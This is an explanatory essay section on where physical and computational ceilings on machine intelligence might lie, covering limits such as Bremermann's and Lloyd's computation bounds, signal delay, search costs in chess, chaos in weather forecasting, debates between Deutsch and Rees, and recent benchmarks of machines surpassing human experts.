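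## Where would the ceiling on intelligence lie?

Hofman's limit for primate brains doesn't apply to a thinking machine, because a machine doesn't need axons or a skull. It still has to obey the laws of physics, and some problems stay hard no matter how fast a machine runs.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that AI could stop improving at several different ceilings. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of its chips. A system with ideal hardware and software would still have limited matter and energy, and even a perfect reasoner wouldn't know everything. Engineers could get past the limits of silicon or neural networks by switching to another technology, but they can't get past the limits set by physics.

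### How much could a kilogram compute?

In 1962 the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed a speed limit that depends only on a computer's mass. A mass $m$ is equivalent to an energy $mc^2$, and quantum theory relates energy to frequency through Planck's constant, $h$. Dividing the energy by $h$ gives

$$\frac{mc^2}{h}\approx1.36\times10^{50}\ \text{bits per second for one kilogram}$$

Physicists have largely disputed his use of the uncertainty principle to derive this, as *Quantum speed limits* (2017) notes. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), reached a similar number by a sounder route. To flip a bit, a physical system has to move into a state that is fully distinguishable from the old one. By a result called the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with average energy $E$ above its minimum needs at least $h/4E$ seconds to do this. The most operations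 it can do in a second is therefore

$$\frac{4E}{h}\approx5.4\times10^{50}\ \text{for one kilogram}$$

This is exactly four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't help, because each one then runs more slowly.

*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) reports that quantum computers already reach this bound if we count only the energy of the interactions that switch their bits, while biological processing runs far below it. But energy alone may not limit speed. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) describes quantum systems whose clock speed can grow without limit relative to their energy as the computation gets longer. He argues that a speed limit also requires assumptions about how densely a computer can pack information and how fast signals can travel.

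The Bekenstein bound limits memory. Quantum uncertainty blurs together states that are too similar, so a region of finite size and energy has a finite number of distinguishable states. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, gives the most bits that a sphere of radius $R$ metres and mass $M$ kilograms can hold as

$$I\le\frac{2\pi RE}{\hbar c\ln2}\approx2.6\times10^{43}\,MR$$

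where $\hbar$ is $h/2\pi$. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, that is about 1.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits. Lloyd gets a much lower figure by counting the states that the litre could hold if all its mass became radiation. He also works out what the same kilogram could do as ordinary matter or as a black hole:

| | Operations per second | Memory in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One kilogram turned into radiation, in one litre | 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> | 2.1 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
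| One kilogram as a black hole | 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup>, for about 10<sup>-19</sup> seconds | 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter, one bit per atom | about 10<sup>40</sup> | about 10<sup>25</sup> |
| A human brain | 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is probably enough to match it | about 10<sup>15</sup> |

Nobody is likely to build the fastest of these. Lloyd compares the inside of his one-litre computer, at about 600 million degrees, to a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting its errors would also produce heat. Even with one error in every 10 billion operations, the computer would have to give off about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, as much as the Sun.

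The figure for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains roughly 10<sup>25</sup> atomic nuclei, and Lloyd supposes that each one stores a bit that can flip 10<sup>15</sup> times a second. Sandberg explains that much faster switching would take more energy than the bonds between atoms can withstand. Even if each FLOP takes ten thousand bit operations, a kilogram of matter could do 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP/s, which is 10<sup>21</sup> times Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain.

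Heat lowers this ceiling a great deal. Under the Landauer limit, a kilowatt can erase at most about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> bits a second at room temperature. If every step of a computation erased a bit, a kilowatt would support about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. That equals the output of 30,000 brains, and is several hundred times what a brain does per watt. To get closer to 10<sup>36</sup>, the computer would have to run almost entirely on reversible steps, which Wolpert doubts is practical. Even without them, physics seems to leave a lot of room above the brain.

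### Size against delay

A larger computer can do more operations, but its parts have to wait longer to hear from one another. Sandberg measures this with the ratio

$$S=\frac{L}{vt}$$

where $L$ is the computer's length, $v$ is the speed of its signals and $t$ is the time one basic step takes. $S$ is then the number of steps the computer could complete while a signal crosses it.

| System | Time to cross | Time per step | $S$ |
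|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, with signals at 100 m/s | 1 ms | 1 ms | 1 |
| Brain, with 1 µm axons | 23 ms | 1 ms | 23 |
| Chip 3 cm wide, with signals at light speed | 0.1 ns | 0.5 ns | 0.2 |
| Data centre 300 m long | 1.4 µs | 0.5 ns | 2,900 |
| Sandberg's "Zeus" | 0.04 s | 0.001 ns | 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Sandberg's "Uranos" | 660 s | 0.001 ns | 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> |

Zeus is an imaginary computer, a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 km and nearly twice the mass of the Earth. If it were much larger, its own gravity would crush it. Like a large brain, it would consist mostly of wiring, with processors only in the outermost 1,350 metres. Zeus could do up to 10<sup>49</sup> operations a second, but at its operating temperature of 4 degrees above absolute zero, it could get rid of only enough heat to erase about 3 × 10<sup>32</sup> bits a second.

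Uranos is a swarm of machines that surrounds the Sun at the Earth's distance. It could erase about 30 trillion times as many bits a second as Zeus, but signals between its distant parts would take an average of 11 minutes. Sandberg also describes a third computer, a ball of extremely dense matter 100 km in radius, and hopes that rapid rotation would keep it from collapsing. By his own formula, that much mass collapses into a black hole if it fits within about 740,000 km, and a ball this small could not spin nearly fast enough to prevent that.

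Sandberg, much like Bostrom, argues that signal delay limits the size of a mind. The human mind takes at least a tenth of a second to act as a whole, and light covers 30,000 km in that time, so a mind that thinks at human speed could be no wider than that. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster could be at most 30 km across, and one a million times faster at most 30 metres.

A larger mind could still work if most of its thinking were local. Sandberg notes that our brains handle much of perception and movement with fast, specialised systems and use slower ones when necessary. He suggests that a giant mind could have many more such layers. Decisions involving the whole mind would be slow, and it might work more like a company or a civilisation than a person.

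### How much ability does more computing buy?

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. To examine every possible line of play $d$ moves deep, counting each player's turn as one move, a program has to consider about $35^d$ positions. With $N$ times as much computing, it can therefore look ahead

$$\frac{\log N}{\log 35}$$

more moves. For $N=10^7$, Legg's ratio between the power of a data centre and that of a brain, this is about 4.5. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would get only 44 moves deep if it ran for the age of the universe and checked a position with every operation. Many chess games last 80 moves or more by this count.

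Chess programs get around this by not examining every line of play. If one reply refutes a move, a program can skip the other replies. At best, this lets it search twice as deep with the same amount of computing, so ten million times as much computing lets it look about nine moves further ahead.

Better judgement helps even more. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018), Silver and colleagues played AlphaZero, which had learned which lines were worth examining, against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, yet AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost only 6. AlphaZero did much more arithmetic for each position, so this was not a thousandfold saving in computing.

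Better methods have produced similar gains elsewhere. Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), gives the example of the fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. For $N$ measurements, it reduces the work from about $N^2$ steps to $N\log N$. With a million measurements, that is about 50,000 times less work. He also points out that programs routinely solve practical cases of some logic problems, even though nobody expects to find a method that solves every case quickly.

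Some calculations gain little from extra processors because each step needs the result of the one before. To follow three stars as they pull on one another, a computer has to work out where they are at one moment before it can work out where they go next. Faster processors speed this up, but more processors hardly help. Adding a thousand numbers, by contrast, is easy to divide up. A thousand people can do it in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on.

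Weather forecasting has a limit that better methods can't remove. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose errors double every 1.5 days. If the initial error is $e$ and the largest useful error is $E$, a forecast lasts for

$$T=1.5\,\log_2\frac{E}{e}\ \text{days}$$

If errors in a weather forecast double about every day and a half, data a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by about 15 days, since $\log_2 1000$ is nearly 10. Data a million times more accurate extend it by about 30. In the real atmosphere, each improvement in the data may add less time than the last, because errors in small features grow faster, as the meteorologist Edward Lorenz calculated in 1969.

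A better chess program can skip useless lines because the rules and the position contain everything it needs. A weather forecaster, however, lacks some of the facts about the atmosphere. A better model can avoid adding errors of its own, but it can't recover details that nobody measured, and the errors from those gaps would double just as fast in a perfect model. An intelligent system could still predict averages, such as how much warmer July will be than January. It could also sometimes control an outcome it can't reliably predict, as a person does by placing a die with the six facing up instead of throwing it.

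A fast mind still has to wait for facts. Someone who thought a thousand times faster than we do would experience a five-year drug trial as 5,000 years. They could use that time to design better experiments, but patients would not respond to the drug any sooner.

Legg suggested in the Google DeepMind podcast that computational complexity may keep machines near human level on some tasks. That could happen where people are already near the best possible performance. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no superintelligence could beat one. On hard problems where people do badly, complexity alone doesn't keep machines near our level, because there may be shortcuts people haven't found.

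### Could people understand everything a machine can?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that people can understand anything that any mind could understand. His argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) starts from the fact that a universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. He had proposed in 1985 that such a computer can also simulate any physical process. A person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any program, so in principle people can do any computation that a machine can. Deutsch goes further and claims that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that has an explanation. If so, an AI could surpass us only in speed and memory, and we could use computers to get more of both. He compares believing in things that can't be explained to believing in the supernatural.

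A difference in "only speed and memory" can still be enormous. A person who did one multiplication every ten seconds would take about 700 million years to do what one B200 chip does in a second. If Deutsch is right, machines can't be much more intelligent than people by Chalmers's definition, which excludes speed, but they could be far more intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition, because they would achieve goals that no person could achieve in a lifetime.

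A person may also be able to follow every step of a proof without understanding the whole. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border differ. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases. People can understand the strategy and test the program, but nobody holds all the cases in mind at once. Deutsch could reply that mathematicians may yet find a simpler proof, as they often do, and that understanding doesn't require holding every detail in mind.

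Rees (2014) rejects the belief stated in his title, *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*. Our brains evolved to cope with life on the African savannah, and he suspects that parts of reality are as far beyond us as Euclidean geometry is beyond a monkey. To the objection that anything can be computed, he replies that computing something is different from understanding it. The rule for drawing the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed geometric pattern, is very short, but nobody could picture the result from the rule alone. A computer that tracked every atom in a breaking wave would not explain why waves break. People understand waves through ideas such as turbulence, which don't refer to atoms.

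These examples show that calculation differs from understanding, but they don't show that any truth is permanently beyond us. People came to understand a great deal about the Mandelbrot set after computers drew it. The comparison with monkeys is also weaker than it looks, because monkeys can't write anything down or build on thousands of years of recorded argument. Deutsch thinks people crossed a threshold that other animals did not.

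Rees writes in Prospect that any universe complicated enough to produce us may be too complicated for us to understand. He imagines a machine that tests millions of possible materials and finds a room-temperature superconductor. It might make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize without anyone knowing why the material works.

Both views are hard to test, because nobody can give an example of a truth that people can't grasp. But machines might produce a theory that predicts the world well and that no one can learn, even after years of teaching. This would be strong evidence for Rees's view. If people could always learn theories produced by machines once someone found a good way to teach them, that would support Deutsch's view.

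### Do returns to intelligence diminish?

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that a better brain achieves little by itself. People think with the help of language, tools and institutions, so he expects these to limit what any one mind can do. He notes that the physicist Richard Feynman reportedly had an IQ of 126, while most people with an IQ of 170 achieve far less.

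This example proves little, because people with an IQ of at least 126 outnumber those above 170 by more than 25,000 to one. Most great scientists would come from the larger group even if the extra points helped enormously.

Chollet's argument from the history of science is more persuasive. Scientists improve their own tools, and their number has grown exponentially, yet he judges that progress has been roughly linear. The easy discoveries come first, and a larger field is harder to coordinate. But the effect of adding more people of the usual ability may be a poor guide to what better minds would do. Linear progress also has no ceiling, though it might take a long time to reach a given level.

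The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), where he objects to the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human intelligence. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Thorstad also expects the slowest part of the research process to hold back the rest, and doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power.

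Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) provide evidence for that doubt in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that steady improvements in performance required exponential growth in computing power, as the examples of the game tree and the weather would lead us to expect.

How much a steady improvement matters depends on the scale, though. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player whose rating is $D$ points higher should score on average

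$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. If each tenfold increase in computing added the same number of points, a graph would show only steady progress, but after a few such increases the weaker player would almost never win. Diminishing returns therefore make it expensive to get far above human level, but they don't put a ceiling there.

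Thorstad's argument applies mainly to the strong conclusion, that engineers can soon build something far more intelligent than people. He could be right about self-improvement even if decades of ordinary research eventually produce machines far more intelligent than people.

### What happens when machines pass people?

If human intelligence were close to a general ceiling, machines' improvement should slow sharply as they reached our level, but that did not happen in chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs have kept improving since. The best are now rated around 3,600, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2,882. Taken literally, a gap of about 700 points means the program would score about 98% against the person. The exact gap is uncertain because programs and people mostly play in separate competitions.

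How far people are below the ceiling depends on the game. In draughts (checkers in the United States), the best player, Marion Tinsley, was much closer to it. He lost fewer than ten games in a career of some 45 years. Schaeffer and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Their program can never lose, so no future machine will beat it, however intelligent.

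A machine can also be better than people on average and still have serious weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to find flaws in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, although they otherwise played Go badly. People could learn the winning strategy and beat KataGo themselves.

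Persuasion is messier than board games, whose exact rules make them unusually easy for machines to practise. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional fundraising canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real-money donations.

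Leading professionals are a better benchmark than untrained volunteers for testing whether machines exceed human level. But "three times as effective" refers to donations rather than intelligence, and we can't tell from donations alone whether the machines understood their listeners better or just produced relevant facts faster. The result also sets no upper limit, since a later system might raise even more.

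FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by Epoch AI, does have an upper limit. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch released the tier in July 2025, it had 50 problems, and the best AI system solved about 5% of them. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version that September. The model then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best systems from each other.

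The result rules out a ceiling for machines below the level of these problems. It can't show how far above that level the machines are, because a system that barely solves every problem gets the same score as one that solves them all easily. With only 43 problems in the test, a system that solved them all could still fail on up to 7% of similar problems, with 95% confidence. And because the people who set the test had to know the answers, a perfect score can't show that a machine can solve problems that no person can. It may still mean that the machine is better than any one mathematician, since few people could solve problems from so many fields.

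This limit does not apply to unsolved problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians have had little time to examine them. Where the proofs are correct, the model has settled questions that people had not, though people might have done so if they had spent enough time on them.
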